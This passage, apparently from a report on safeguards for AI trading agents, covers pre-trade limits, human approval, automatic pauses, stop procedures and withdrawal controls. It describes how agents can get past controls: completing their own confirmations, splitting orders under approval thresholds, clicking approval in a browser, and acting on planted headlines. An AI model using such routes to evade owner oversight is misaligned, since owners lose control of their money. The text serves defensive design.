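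For crypto, a smart contract can check a daily cap and deduct the new amount in a single step. The network runs the contract's transactions one after another, so two transactions cannot both use the last $2,000 of the allowance. The contract can count tokens but does not have their dollar price, so a dollar cap needs an oracle, a service that supplies outside data to the blockchain. Anyone who can falsify the oracle's price can get around the cap. A signing service can obtain prices more easily, but anyone who steals the key can bypass the service.

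The code for a limit may exist without ever running. The tool server of Webull, a US broker, has caps on order value and quantity in its code, but Wang and Saxena found that neither of the functions that check option orders used them. The tool server of another broker, Alpaca, doesn't check for uncovered options, but Alpaca's brokerage system rejects such orders from every customer. An owner can find out which limits are enforced by sending an order that breaks each one, preferably in a practice account.

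### Limits as machine-checked proofs

Some researchers propose enforcing limits with mathematical proofs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes a system in which compliance staff write limits in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI system translates the limits into Lean, a programming language with a checker that verifies proofs step by step. When an agent proposes a trade, the software sends it only if the checker confirms a proof that the trade obeys every limit.

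The proof does not show that the policy was translated correctly. "Available daily capital" could mean the cash at the start of the day or the cash left now. Both versions can be valid Lean code, so the checker cannot detect which one the staff intended. Rashie calls the translation the system's primary vulnerability because an attacker who manipulated it could get forbidden trades approved. Xia and colleagues add that a language model may translate the same policy differently each time, although a risk check should always give the same answer.

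The proof also does not verify the capital figure, so a stale balance would produce a valid proof about the wrong amount. Rashie does not test the system on trades. The paper's figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. For a simple limit such as the 10% cap, a comparison in ordinary code gives the same answer and is simpler. Proofs are more useful when many rules interact and a programmer could overlook a combination.

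In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent must submit each tool call with a proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract, whatever result the tool returns. The agent can reach the tools only through a separate program, the Airlock, which checks the proof. In the paper's main example, an agent books a trip with a budget of €2,000 including fees. It can choose any bookings that meet the contract's other conditions, as long as it proves that each one keeps the total within the budget.

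Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The guarantee assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate and that outside services behave as described. The contract also has to express what the parties want.

An owner who applied this method to the $50,000 account could prove little about the daily-loss limit. Suppose the contract capped losses at $1,000 a day. The agent could prove it would stay within the cap while it held $1,000 of shares bought with cash, since they can fall only to zero. It could not prove this for $40,000 of shares if the system's description of the market allowed for a 10% overnight price drop. If the description left out such drops, the checker might accept the proof, but the account could still lose $4,000 overnight.

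## How much does human approval of each order add?

Pre-trade limits don't block a trade the owner doesn't want if it falls within them. For example, an agent allowed to trade any stock could confuse two companies with similar names and buy $100 of the wrong one. The order would be within every cap on size, but an owner who reads it before it goes out will probably notice the mistake. Approval is good at catching errors visible in the order itself, but it does not cap the loss from errors the owner misses.

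### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only advises | Decides on and places every order | The person may copy a bad recommendation |
| Approval of every order | Accepts or refuses each order the agent prepares | Attention fades with repetition |
| Approval above a threshold | Sees only the large or unusual orders | Small orders add up |
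| No approval | Reads about trades afterwards | Nobody can refuse an order |

An agent that only advises needs no trading permission, so the broker would reject any order it sent.

Of the 26 options systems that Wang and Saxena scored, four only advise, and in two more the model can only veto trades that ordinary code has chosen. Three require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration. Ten have no approval step. The remaining seven have a confirmation step that the agent can complete itself, that is off by default, or that a documented setting removes. The last two groups total 17 systems that can trade without a person.

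Like an order-size cap, a $500 approval threshold has to apply to the combined value of recent orders, or the agent could place ten $490 orders without asking. The approval screen could also show the running total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, including one organised around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Such a screen would show an owner that the tenth order brings the day's purchases to $4,900.

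### What the products require

Brokers and exchanges use the word "confirmation" for very different steps.

| Product | Who completes the confirmation | Can the agent trade without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| TradeStation | The customer | No |
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | The customer | No |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Nobody | Yes, with cash set aside for it |
| tastytrade | The agent | Yes |
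| Kraken | The agent | Yes |
| Robinhood's own agents | The customer, by default | Yes, if the customer turns approvals off |
| Outside agents at Robinhood | The customer, if the agent asks | Yes, if the customer tells it to |

The US broker tastytrade requires a dry run before each order. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, the agent sends the order to a simulation tool, which returns a single-use code valid for 60 seconds. The agent then submits the order with the code. The code works only for the exact order simulated, so an agent can't simulate an order for one share and then submit one for a thousand. But the agent both requests and uses the code, and no person has to see either step. *Agent Quickstart*, tastytrade's guide for agents, states that trading with real money "requires explicit human approval". The code does not enforce this, and the broker's disclosures allow for unattended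 trading.

At the crypto exchange Kraken, the agent must add the words "acknowledged: true" to any order, withdrawal or transfer. A language model can write those words as easily as it writes the rest of the order, and whoever starts the server can switch the requirement off.

Interactive Brokers, another US broker, was one of the three systems that required approval of every order when Wang and Saxena scored them. The others were TradeStation and a small open-source program for crypto options. In August, Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* said that an agent's instructions "never become orders automatically". By late October, the company was advertising an Autonomous Trading option, described in its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, that lets an agent trade without confirmation in a separate part of the account. By Wang and Saxena's definition, TradeStation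 would then be the only broker left that requires a person to approve every order.

The new option may still be safer than the standard connection. It rules out margin and short selling, so customers should lose no more than the cash they have set aside. With the standard connection, a customer with the highest options approval can accept an order to sell an uncovered call, which has unlimited potential loss. TradeStation's customers can do the same, and both brokers allow this despite requiring a person to approve every order.

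To qualify for Autonomous Trading, a customer must approve at least ten of the agent's trades, of $100 or more each, within two weeks. This is a weak test of the agent. If one in 50 of its orders is wrong, and the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that ten orders contain no error.

Approvals are on by default for Robinhood's own agents, but customers can turn them off. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents and that not all customers have them. Under Robinhood's agreement for its employee test, a customer who turned approvals off might not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear before a trade.

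### Why a reviewer can miss a bad order

The approval screen shows the order but not what the agent read before writing it. If a planted article has led the agent to leave out a protective put, the owner sees an order to sell one put, which brings in cash and looks like many earlier trades. Nothing on the screen shows that the protective put is missing. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help, because the article has shaped them.

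An accurate ticket can also be hard to judge. An option's price depends partly on implied volatility, a measure of how much traders expect the share price to move. Implied volatility often rises before a company's results and falls afterwards. In Wang and Saxena's example, a trader buys a 30-day call with an exercise price equal to the current share price when implied volatility is 80%. If implied volatility then falls to 25%, the trader loses money unless the share rises by more than 8.7%. An owner who expects a 5% rise might approve the purchase, be right about the share and still lose money. The ticket may quote a statistic to show that the option is cheap, but the owner cannot check that statistic against a price chart.

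An owner would probably notice other mistakes, such as an order for 100 shares instead of $100 worth, or a transfer of all the agent's tokens like the one Lobstar Wilde made. Approval therefore works better against misread instructions than against planted text that leads to an ordinary-looking order.

A careful reviewer reduces the number of bad orders but still misses some. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten bad orders lets through two of every 20. If the account allows uncovered calls, either of those two could produce an unlimited loss, so approval cannot replace a cap on the maximum loss.

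### How reliably people review repeated prompts

People review automated recommendations less carefully than they might expect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Some participants had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, usually correctly. They did worse at monitoring than participants without it. They missed events that the computer failed to report and followed wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. A trading agent with a good record could have the same effect on its owner.

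Recent evidence on AI agents comes mostly from software development, where programmers approve commands and file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do, such as when it showed a command to run a script but not the script's contents. Incident reports leave out the bad actions that users caught, so these figures do not show how often review fails.

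In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a system could start approving a type of action automatically if its user always approves it. But a user may have approved the last 50 orders out of habit, so those approvals don't necessarily show trust. An approval threshold should change only when the owner deliberately changes it.

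Traders may behave differently from programmers, and they have money at stake. But the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click was a professional handling a very large order.

A broker could measure its customers' attention by occasionally showing them a bad test order that its gateway would never send. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans. The test should also include good orders, because a customer who refuses everything would catch every bad one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mixes 11 actions that the task required with 7 that went beyond it.

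### What a sound approval looks like

Wang and Saxena recommend that a confirmation travel through a channel the agent does not control, apply only to one exact order and show a maximum loss calculated by the broker. It should also expire quickly, and the broker should treat silence as refusal. A broker could combine these features as follows:

1. The agent submits an order. The broker first applies its pre-trade limits, so nobody has to review an order that the software should reject.
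2. The broker sends the ticket to the owner's phone. It shows the account, the instrument, the quantity, the worst acceptable price, the resulting position and the maximum loss before and after the trade.
3. The owner approves with a fingerprint or a separate security key. The broker links the approval to a code calculated from the order, so changing any detail makes the approval invalid.
4. The broker checks the limits again, because prices and positions may have changed, and sends the order. The approval cannot be used twice.
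5. If the owner does not answer within, say, two minutes, the broker cancels the request.

The separate device matters because some agents can operate a web browser, and if the owner is logged in to the broker in that browser, the agent could press the approval button itself. Interactive Brokers warns that linking such an agent gives it full control of the account. tastytrade's code already expires quickly and applies to one exact order, so tastytrade could turn it into a real approval by sending it to the owner's phone instead of returning it to the agent.

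The owner of a crypto wallet can hold a second key on a separate device and have the smart account require both signatures. The device must show what the transaction will do. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether from the exchange Bybit after altering the web page that its staff used to approve transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction that several staff members signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

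A refusal should cover more than the exact order. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means if an agent can find another way. If the owner refuses a large stock purchase, the agent might split it into orders below the approval threshold. The broker could block further purchases of that stock until the owner lifts the block.

### Can approval keep pace with trading?

An agent that sends ten orders a minute gives a reviewer six seconds to check each one. At 50 orders a day, 30-second reviews would take 25 minutes in total, spread over the whole trading day. Prices also move while the agent waits. If it proposes buying at $48.90 and the reviewer answers 20 minutes later, the reason for the trade may no longer hold. People sometimes find confirmations too slow even for their own orders, and Robinhood's *Auto-send* lets customers skip them when trading shares from a mobile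 chart.

The objection is sound for frequent trading, and it is one reason the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden doubts that people can approve every action. It is weaker for an agent that buys $100 of shares a few times a month. The owner of a busier agent can also require approval only for steps that are rare and hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable sequence of checks. Software first blocks actions the owner never allows, then passes low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person.

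For a trading agent, the software might always block uncovered options and pass purchases of listed stocks within the limits. A person would then have to approve:

- the first trade in a new stock, token or type of option;
- an increase in any limit, or permission to borrow;
- a transfer to a new address or bank account;
- a change of model, tools or standing instructions.

An owner can also reduce the number of prompts by approving a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace prompts for each step with a single decision on the whole plan. For example, an owner could approve purchases of $100 after each 2% fall, up to $1,000 a month. Ordinary code would then check every order against those terms, since the agent might not follow its own plan.

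Neither method catches a bad order that fits the approved terms, such as a purchase prompted by a false headline. Only the pre-trade limits cap that loss. Fewer prompts also make each answer more important, because an attacker who gets the owner to approve one higher limit may not need to ask again. The broker can reduce this danger by showing the old and new limits side by side and waiting a day before an increase takes effect. Lower limits should take effect at once. Orders that only reduce risk should need no approval, because the agent might need to sell while the owner is asleep.

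## Which signals should pause an agent, and what does a pause stop?

Pre-trade limits and human approval each check one order at a time. An agent with a false record of its holdings can keep sending orders that pass both, so an owner also needs software that detects signs of failure and pauses the agent. The pause must be automatic because people may not read a warning, as happened with Knight's 97 e-mails. A paused agent cannot add risk, but its open positions remain.

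### Levels of pause

Owners and brokers can restrict an agent by degrees.

| Level | What the agent can still do | What remains in the account |
|---|---|---|
| No new risk | Cancel orders, close positions, buy protection | Positions and open orders |
| Reduce-only | Cancel orders, shrink existing positions | Positions and open orders |
| Cancel open orders | Whatever the level in force allows | Positions and protective orders |
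| Revoke credentials | Nothing | Positions, and any orders that nobody has cancelled |

Suppose an agent has sold a put but has not yet bought the second put that would limit its loss. A "no new risk" rule still lets it buy the second put, because the purchase lowers the account's maximum loss. A reduce-only rule blocks that purchase because it opens a new position, so the agent can only buy back the put it sold.

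Blocking new orders does not affect orders already waiting at the venue. A waiting order to buy can fill an hour later and add risk, so the software should normally cancel such orders when it pauses an agent.

A reduce-only agent can still do damage by selling. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena showed language models a fake headline, and the models sold whole positions. A reduce-only check would have allowed those sales. If someone may have planted false news or stolen the agent's credentials, the broker should reject all orders from the agent. The broker can suspend the credentials, which is easy to reverse, or revoke them.

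An agent can keep trading after its owner revokes its access token if the broker's gateway checks only the token's digital signature and expiry time. At ten orders a minute, an agent with an hour left on its token could send 600 more orders. To prevent this, the gateway has to check every request against a current list of revoked tokens. The owner also has to revoke the token that renews access and any tokens held by sub-agents, and cancel scheduled tasks.

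In a crypto wallet, removing a session key does not cancel the token approvals the agent signed earlier. Nobody can revoke the private key of an ordinary address, so if a thief has copied it, the owner has to move the funds.

### Signals and first responses

The thresholds below are examples for an agent with a $50,000 account. An owner would adjust them to the agent's normal behaviour.

| Signal | How to measure it | First response |
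|---|---|---|
| Records disagree | Shares, open orders or cash differ from the broker's in two comparisons ten seconds apart | Suspend credentials |
| Burst of orders | More than ten orders in a minute | No new risk, cancel open orders |
| Burst of rejections | Five rejected orders in a minute | No new risk |
| Attempts outside scope | Three altered versions of a refused request | Suspend credentials |
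| Loss or drawdown | A 3% loss in a day, or 15% below the account's peak | No new risk, cancel open orders |
| Stale or conflicting prices | The last price is over 10 seconds old, or two sources differ by 1% | No new risk until the sources agree |
| Lost heartbeat | The agent's program misses two status messages, due every 5 seconds | Cancel open orders that add risk |
| Unapproved change | The model version or configuration fingerprint differs from the approved one | Suspend credentials |

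When the agent's records disagree with the broker's, every decision the agent makes may rest on a wrong number, so even its sales are suspect. If the broker has an order that is missing from the agent's log, the agent's credentials may have been stolen, and the broker should revoke them. Some mismatches are harmless. A fill may take a few seconds to reach the agent's record, and comparing the records twice removes most mismatches of this kind. A two-for-one stock split doubles the number of shares overnight, but a feed of splits and dividends removes most mismatches from such events.

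Counting cancellations can reveal a loop that counting orders misses. Nandi and colleagues' simulated market used a throttle that refuses new orders from an account that has sent at least 20 orders in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them. The throttle always allows cancellations, so a paused account can still withdraw its orders.

Some signals depend on the strategy. Permafrost's *Risk and the killswitch* describes an open-source program that halts a crypto agent after a set daily loss or drawdown. The program also monitors the regular payments between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a token's price and never expire. Some agents buy a token and sell the future to collect these payments. If the payments change direction, the agent no longer has a reason to hold the trade, so Permafrost halts it even if it hasn't lost money.

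Controls for bad price data are often incomplete. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena examined 26 options systems and found none with a fully enforced response to price gaps, trading halts and stale data.

A heartbeat, or regular status message, is useful only if it shows that the agent's program is working. A separate timer can keep sending heartbeats while the rest of the program is stuck, so the program should send each one only after it has finished a round of checks.

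### The cost of false alarms

A loss limit sometimes trips when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent is working properly and its daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. It has a 0.135% chance of losing 3% or more in a day, so a 3% limit checked only at the close trips about once in 741 trading days.

If the software checks continuously, the limit trips about twice as often, or once in 370 days. An account that has just reached a 3% loss is as likely to recover as to fall further by the close, so it ends below the limit on only about half the days when it touches the limit.

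A broker with 10,000 such agents, all trading independently, would have about 27 false stops a day. If two other agents a day reached the limit because of real faults, only 2 of the 29 stops would be genuine, and staff who find nothing wrong in the other 27 may begin to check less carefully.

Real returns have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that extreme days are more common. One standard model is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scaled to the same 1% standard deviation, it gives a close below the 3% limit about once in 144 days, compared with once in 741 under a normal distribution. A tighter limit of 1.5% would trip less often, about once in 25 days instead of once in 15, because heavy-tailed returns also include more quiet days.

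Correlation between agents leaves the average at 27 stops a day but concentrates them on fewer days. If all 10,000 agents held the same shares, they would all stop on one day in 370, and none would stop on the other days. If the correlation between any two agents were 0.5, there would usually be no stops on a day when the market did not move, but about 1,070 agents would end below the limit on a day when it fell by three standard deviations. A broker that needs a person to review every stop would be overwhelmed on such days.

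The broker could reduce these false alarms by comparing each agent's result with what its opening holdings would have earned that day without any trades. A large gap suggests that the agent's trading caused the loss. The plain loss limit is still necessary, because the owner loses the money whatever the cause.

A small change to an order-rate threshold can greatly change how often it pauses an agent that is working normally. If an agent sends an average of two orders a minute at random times, it will send seven or more in a single minute almost twice per trading day, but ten or more only about once in 55 trading days. Raising the threshold from seven to ten lets a runaway agent send three more orders before it is paused, or $7,500 at $2,500 each.

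More sensitive detectors can also stop honest traders. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector that caught all 2,400 test sessions of order patterns designed to evade their simpler rules, but it also flagged 15% of a legitimate large market maker's sessions. That rate may be acceptable for an alert that a person reviews, but a broker that paused the account at every flag would stop this trader in about one in seven sessions.

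Wang and Saxena measured false alarms from a price signal. In their simulated market, software froze the agents' orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell over 60 seconds by more than three times its normal 60-second variation. With 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model, the software averaged 0.6 freezes per calm hour, and 0.2 when the threshold was five times normal variation. Agents based on Gemini's model buy after falls and so move the price more. With them, the software averaged 2.4 freezes per calm hour at the original threshold, which stopped their orders for about 24 minutes.

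### The cost of delay

A higher threshold or a slower check reduces false alarms but lets a faulty agent trade for longer. The value of the orders that get through equals orders per minute, times the value per order, times the delay in minutes.

Suppose an agent sends ten $2,500 orders a minute. If a program compares records once a minute and needs 6 seconds to block the agent, the stop can take 66 seconds, which lets through about $27,500 of orders. If the gateway counts orders as they arrive and blocks the agent within 6 seconds, only about $2,500 gets through.

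These figures are order values, not losses. If the price then falls 1%, the owner loses $250 on the extra $25,000 of shares. The $40,000 exposure cap also limits a purchase loop, however slow the stop is, so a delay costs far more when an agent has no such cap.

A pause that waits for the model is too slow. Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, the multi-agent system mentioned earlier, takes over 240 seconds per decision, which is enough time for this loop to send 40 more orders. A message telling the agent to stop is also no more reliable than a limit in its prompt. The pause therefore has to run at the broker, in the signing service or in a smart contract, where it works whether or not the agent complies.

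A faster model does not solve the problem. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash in which a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents that decided every 240 seconds, the price fell by 17.3%. When the agents decided every 60 seconds, it fell by 35.9%, because they sold into the fall sooner. With the slower agents, the automatic freeze, which used no language model, brought the fall back to 9.2%. The simulation assumed many agents following the same model in one fairly thin market, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single retail agent.

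### A full stop, step by step

A full stop involves more than blocking the agent, because some of its orders have already left its program. At a broker that can block one agent without closing the account, the sequence is:

1. The broker blocks new orders from the agent and its sub-agents. If it cancelled orders first, the agent could replace each one as soon as it disappeared.
2. A stop program lists the open orders from the broker's records. It adds any orders in flight, which the agent has sent but the venue has not yet acknowledged.
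3. The program asks the venue to cancel every order that could add risk. It leaves protective stop orders in place.
4. It waits for the venue to confirm each cancellation, and treats an order as open until then.
5. It adds any late fills to the position and adjusts the protective orders to match.
6. It compares positions, orders and cash with the broker's records again, and repeats steps 2 to 5 if anything is left over.
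7. It saves the agent's log, memory and configuration, tells the owner what the account still holds, and revokes the credentials.

If the credentials may have been stolen, the broker should revoke them in step 1. The stop program then needs its own credentials to cancel the remaining orders.

Suppose the account holds 300 shares, with a protective order to sell all 300 if the price falls to $45, and the agent has an open order to buy 100 more. The program asks the venue to cancel the purchase, but 60 shares fill before the request arrives, and the venue confirms cancelling only the other 40. The account now holds 360 shares, so the program has to raise the protective order to 360. If the open order had been to sell 100 shares and had filled before the cancel request arrived, the account would hold 200, and an unchanged protective order for 300 could leave it 100 shares short.

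The wait in step 4 is necessary because a request to cancel an order does not guarantee that the exchange will cancel it. CME Group's *Order Functionalities*, from the largest US futures exchange operator, lists the trader's request and the exchange's acknowledgement as separate messages. Trading Technologies' *CME overview*, a guide from a trading software company, warns that the exchange may fail to cancel some orders after a lost connection, and advises customers to contact the exchange to find out their correct positions.

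Permafrost follows a shorter sequence. It stops the agent's decision loop, marks the agent as halted and cancels every open order on the futures exchange. If one cancellation fails, it logs the failure and moves on to the next order. This is better than stopping at the first error, but the order it failed to cancel is still live, and somebody has to read the log and try again. Cancelling every order could also remove protective ones.

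### Exchange tools for a lost connection

A stop program on the owner's computer can't cancel orders if the computer is offline, so many venues offer to cancel a trader's orders when the connection drops.

With cancel on disconnect, the venue monitors the connection. At CME, the service is free and on by default for new connections. According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the service cancels resting futures and options orders after an involuntary disconnection, except those the trader has marked to stay open until cancelled or until a certain date. The trader has to re-enter the cancelled orders.

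Other venues use different delays and exceptions. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* sets the trigger at two heartbeat intervals without a message, which means at least 10 seconds. Members can choose whether the cancellation includes longer-lasting orders. At the Singapore exchange SGX, a firm can keep all its orders, deactivate all of them or deactivate only those for the current day. SGX acts 90 seconds after an involuntary logout, according to Trading Technologies. According to Cboe's *Order Persistence*, members of its US stock exchanges can keep auction orders active through a disconnection to avoid missing the auction.

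With a timed cancel-all, often called a dead man's switch, the trader's program sets a countdown at the venue and keeps resetting it. If the resets stop, the countdown runs out and the venue cancels the orders. Kraken's *Dead man's switch* recommends a 60-second countdown with a reset every 15 to 20 seconds, so that a brief network failure does not cancel anything. At Synthetix, a crypto derivatives platform, the countdown can run from 5 seconds to 24 hours. According to Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint*, the crypto exchange limits a trader to ten triggers a day, so an unreliable connection could use up the day's triggers and leave the trader unprotected.

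Neither tool is a complete pause. Polymarket's *Set Auto-Cancel* states that orders placed after the countdown ends are unaffected, so an agent that reconnects to this prediction market can start trading again at once. CME can close a disruptive trader's connection, but the trader's existing orders stay active unless cancel on disconnect is on, according to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*.

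A runaway agent with a good connection will also never trigger either tool. The owner can partly solve this with a timed cancel-all. A program outside the model resets the countdown only if the agent's records match the broker's and its order count is normal. If either check fails or the program crashes, the countdown runs out and the venue cancels the orders. The agent must not be able to reset the countdown itself.

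Retail stock traders usually lack these tools. The exchange monitors its connection with the broker, so it cannot detect when a customer's agent has gone offline. The broker would have to offer its own heartbeat check.

An owner can't rely on the exchange to pause trading in a stock either. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In 300 runs of Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 or 400 agents sold after a fake headline, and this rule never triggered a pause. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

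### Pausing a smart contract

On a decentralised exchange, the owner can build the pause into a smart account. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes widely used contract code, offers a module called Pausable. It stores a yes-or-no value, and each function the developer has marked checks this value before it runs. While the contract is paused, a call to a marked function fails and moves no money. Unmarked functions keep working, so an owner should test every route tokens can take out of the account.

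The owner can give a separate key, often called a guardian key, only the right to pause the account. A monitoring program can hold this key because anyone who steals it could stop the agent but not take the funds.

The pause takes effect only once the network has processed it, and Ethereum adds a new block about every 12 seconds. A swap the agent has already sent may go through in the same block, just before the pause. The guardian's address needs ether for the network fee. An ordinary address has no code to pause, so its owner can only try to replace a waiting transaction by signing another with the same sequence number and a higher fee.

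Developers of other contracts can pause them too. Aave, a lending protocol on Ethereum, can freeze a token, which blocks new loans in it but still lets borrowers repay old ones, or pause it, which blocks repayment as well. An agent that plans to repay its loan if its collateral loses value could be unable to do so during a pause.

### What a pause leaves

A pause stops trading, but the market keeps moving. It would not have prevented the $4,000 overnight loss in the earlier example. Some positions also need attention while the agent is stopped:

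- **Margin.** The broker can still demand more collateral or sell positions at a time of its own choosing. Crypto exchanges usually do this automatically, within seconds.
- **Expiring options.** An agent that would normally close a spread on Friday afternoon, before it expires, can't do so if the broker has suspended the agent on Thursday.
- **Half-built hedges.** If the software stops an agent after it has sold a put but before it has bought the protective one, the account is left with the larger maximum loss.

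When a pause interrupts a half-built hedge, the software should let the agent finish any combination that lowers the maximum loss, or hand the missing order to the owner. A stop can also break an existing hedge. Permafrost, for example, has separate settings for closing futures positions and for selling the tokens they protect. If only the futures setting is on, a stop leaves the account holding the tokens without a hedge.

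A pause could also trap the owner in a falling stock. Wang and Saxena tested this with true bad news that cut a share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares. With the freeze and a 3% loss limit that halted agents, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But the owners lost money because the agents all sold together. One agent's sale would barely move a large stock, so its owner might do better by selling early. Selling during a pause is a separate decision, and the pause should give the owner time to make it.

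### Who may trigger a pause

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. The owner, the broker and the monitoring software should each be able to trigger a pause without the others' consent. The agent may also ask for a pause, but it must not be able to block or lift one.

An attacker who can falsify a price feed could pause thousands of agents at once, or stop a single agent at the worst moment, such as between the two halves of a hedge. To reduce this risk, the owner should require two independent sources for any signal based on prices, and allow monitoring software to restrict an agent but never to sell its positions or move its money. The owner should also receive each pause alert through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a phone.

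Mistakes are probably more common than attacks. If a broker changes the format of its cash balances, every agent's records may disagree with the broker's, and the software may suspend all the agents. The broker should test such a change on a few accounts first. Owners should accept some false alarms, because a mistaken pause usually means some missed trades, while an undetected failure can lose most of the account.

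### Conditions for a restart

A pause caused only by market data can end automatically. The software should use a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing, or the agent will switch on and off repeatedly. For example, it could pause the agent when two price sources differ by 1% and resume only after they have stayed within 0.3% of each other for five minutes.

After any other pause, a person should decide. Even a daily-loss pause should not lift by itself at midnight. Before restarting, the owner should check that:

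- someone has found the cause and fixed it;
- the agent's positions, orders and cash match the broker's records;
- the model, prompt, tools and settings are the approved versions;
- the agent has new credentials, if anyone else could have used the old ones;
- the agent's memory contains nothing that came from the failure.

If an agent has stored a false story or an invented trade in its memory, it may repeat the mistake after a restart. Wang and Saxena recommend saving the model's state and memory at the time of the failure, then replaying the day with clean data to find which inputs were corrupt. Doubtful memories should stay in a separate store until someone has checked them.

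The owner should delete any orders that were waiting when the pause began, since the agent based them on old prices. The agent can then trade under lower limits, such as $500 per order instead of $2,500, until it has completed a week without a new signal. If nobody can find the cause of the pause, the owner can still restart the agent, but only with money they are prepared to lose.

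## How does the owner take capital back?

When an agent is paused, the owner's money stays in the account, partly as cash and partly tied up in positions and open orders. Getting it back safely requires that the agent cannot send capital out of the account and that the owner can recover it without the agent's help.

Letting the owner withdraw capital and preventing the agent from withdrawing it are separate requirements, and a system may meet one without the other. If the owner and the agent both have the private key to a crypto wallet, the owner can empty it at any time, but so can the agent. If a contract locks deposits for six months, the agent can't send them away, but the owner can't recover them during that time either.

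### Withdrawal rights, destinations and recovery keys

| Measure | At a broker | At a centralised exchange | In a smart-contract vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot withdraw | No withdrawal function for agents | API key without withdrawal permission | Key that the contract accepts only for trades |
| Fixed destinations | Linked bank accounts | List of saved addresses | Addresses stored in the contract |
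| Delay on a new destination | Extra identity checks | Waiting period | Time lock |
| Recovery after losing a password or key | Staff check the owner's identity | Staff check the owner's identity | Separate recovery key |
| Multi-party approval | Several signatories on a business account | Several approvers on a business account | Signatures from, say, two of three keys |

Robinhood's published functions for agents do not include withdrawals, so customers make these themselves in the app or on the website. Robinhood says that for 60 days after a deposit, customers may have to verify additional information to withdraw the money to an account other than the one it came from. If the original bank account has closed, they may need to provide photo identification and statements for both accounts. These checks slow down a thief who has the owner's password, but the protection is temporary. As with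 approvals, the owner should log in on a device that the agent cannot control.

Crypto exchanges commonly let customers restrict withdrawals to saved addresses. At Kraken, a program requests a withdrawal by giving the name of an address the customer has already saved, so a planted message can't simply give the agent a new address.

Hyperliquid uses different keys for trading and withdrawals. The owner's master wallet controls the funds and approves an "agent wallet", which holds no money. According to Dwellir's *approveAgent payload*, a guide for developers, the agent wallet can sign trades but not withdrawals. The owner signs withdrawals with the master wallet, so withdrawing doesn't depend on the agent's program. Privy's *agents and subaccounts* explains that the agent wallet can have an expiry date.

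An owner who replaces an agent wallet should create a new address for it. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* explains that blockchains number signed requests so that nobody can submit the same one twice. After an owner removes an agent wallet, Hyperliquid may delete its record of used numbers. Dwellir warns that someone could then resubmit old signed requests, so it advises against reusing the address.

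Some wallets let an agent do much more. The commands listed in MetaMask's *agent wallet* let an agent send tokens, sign raw transactions and move money into and out of lending vaults. An owner who allows all of these needs to limit where the agent can send funds, and the agent must not be able to change that limit.

A blockchain has no staff who can check the owner's identity, so losing the only key to a wallet means losing the money. A smart account can accept a separate recovery key, which the owner keeps offline in another place. The safest kind of recovery key can only send the balance to an address fixed in advance, so a thief who finds the key can't redirect the money.

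Requiring two of three keys protects the owner if one key is lost or stolen, provided the keys are kept in different places and the agent has none of them. Hypercall, a crypto trading platform, requires a separate manager wallet to sign any request to add or remove a trading key, according to its *agent auth* documentation. The owner should test any design by recovering a small amount with the agent switched off.

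### How much is available at once

The owner can usually withdraw only part of the account immediately:

**Available now = equity − margin held for positions − cash reserved for open orders − unsettled proceeds**

Suppose an account has $50,000 of equity, of which $18,000 is margin supporting positions, $4,000 is reserved for open orders and $6,000 is from share sales that have not settled. The owner can withdraw the remaining $22,000.

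| What has to happen | Amount released | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| The venue confirms that it has cancelled the open orders | $4,000 | $26,000 |
| The share sales settle, normally after one trading day | $6,000 | $32,000 |
| The owner closes the positions and the trades settle | $18,000, plus or minus any price change | About $50,000 |

In an account that cannot borrow, the formula uses the full value of any shares instead of margin, because the owner has to sell the shares before withdrawing the money.

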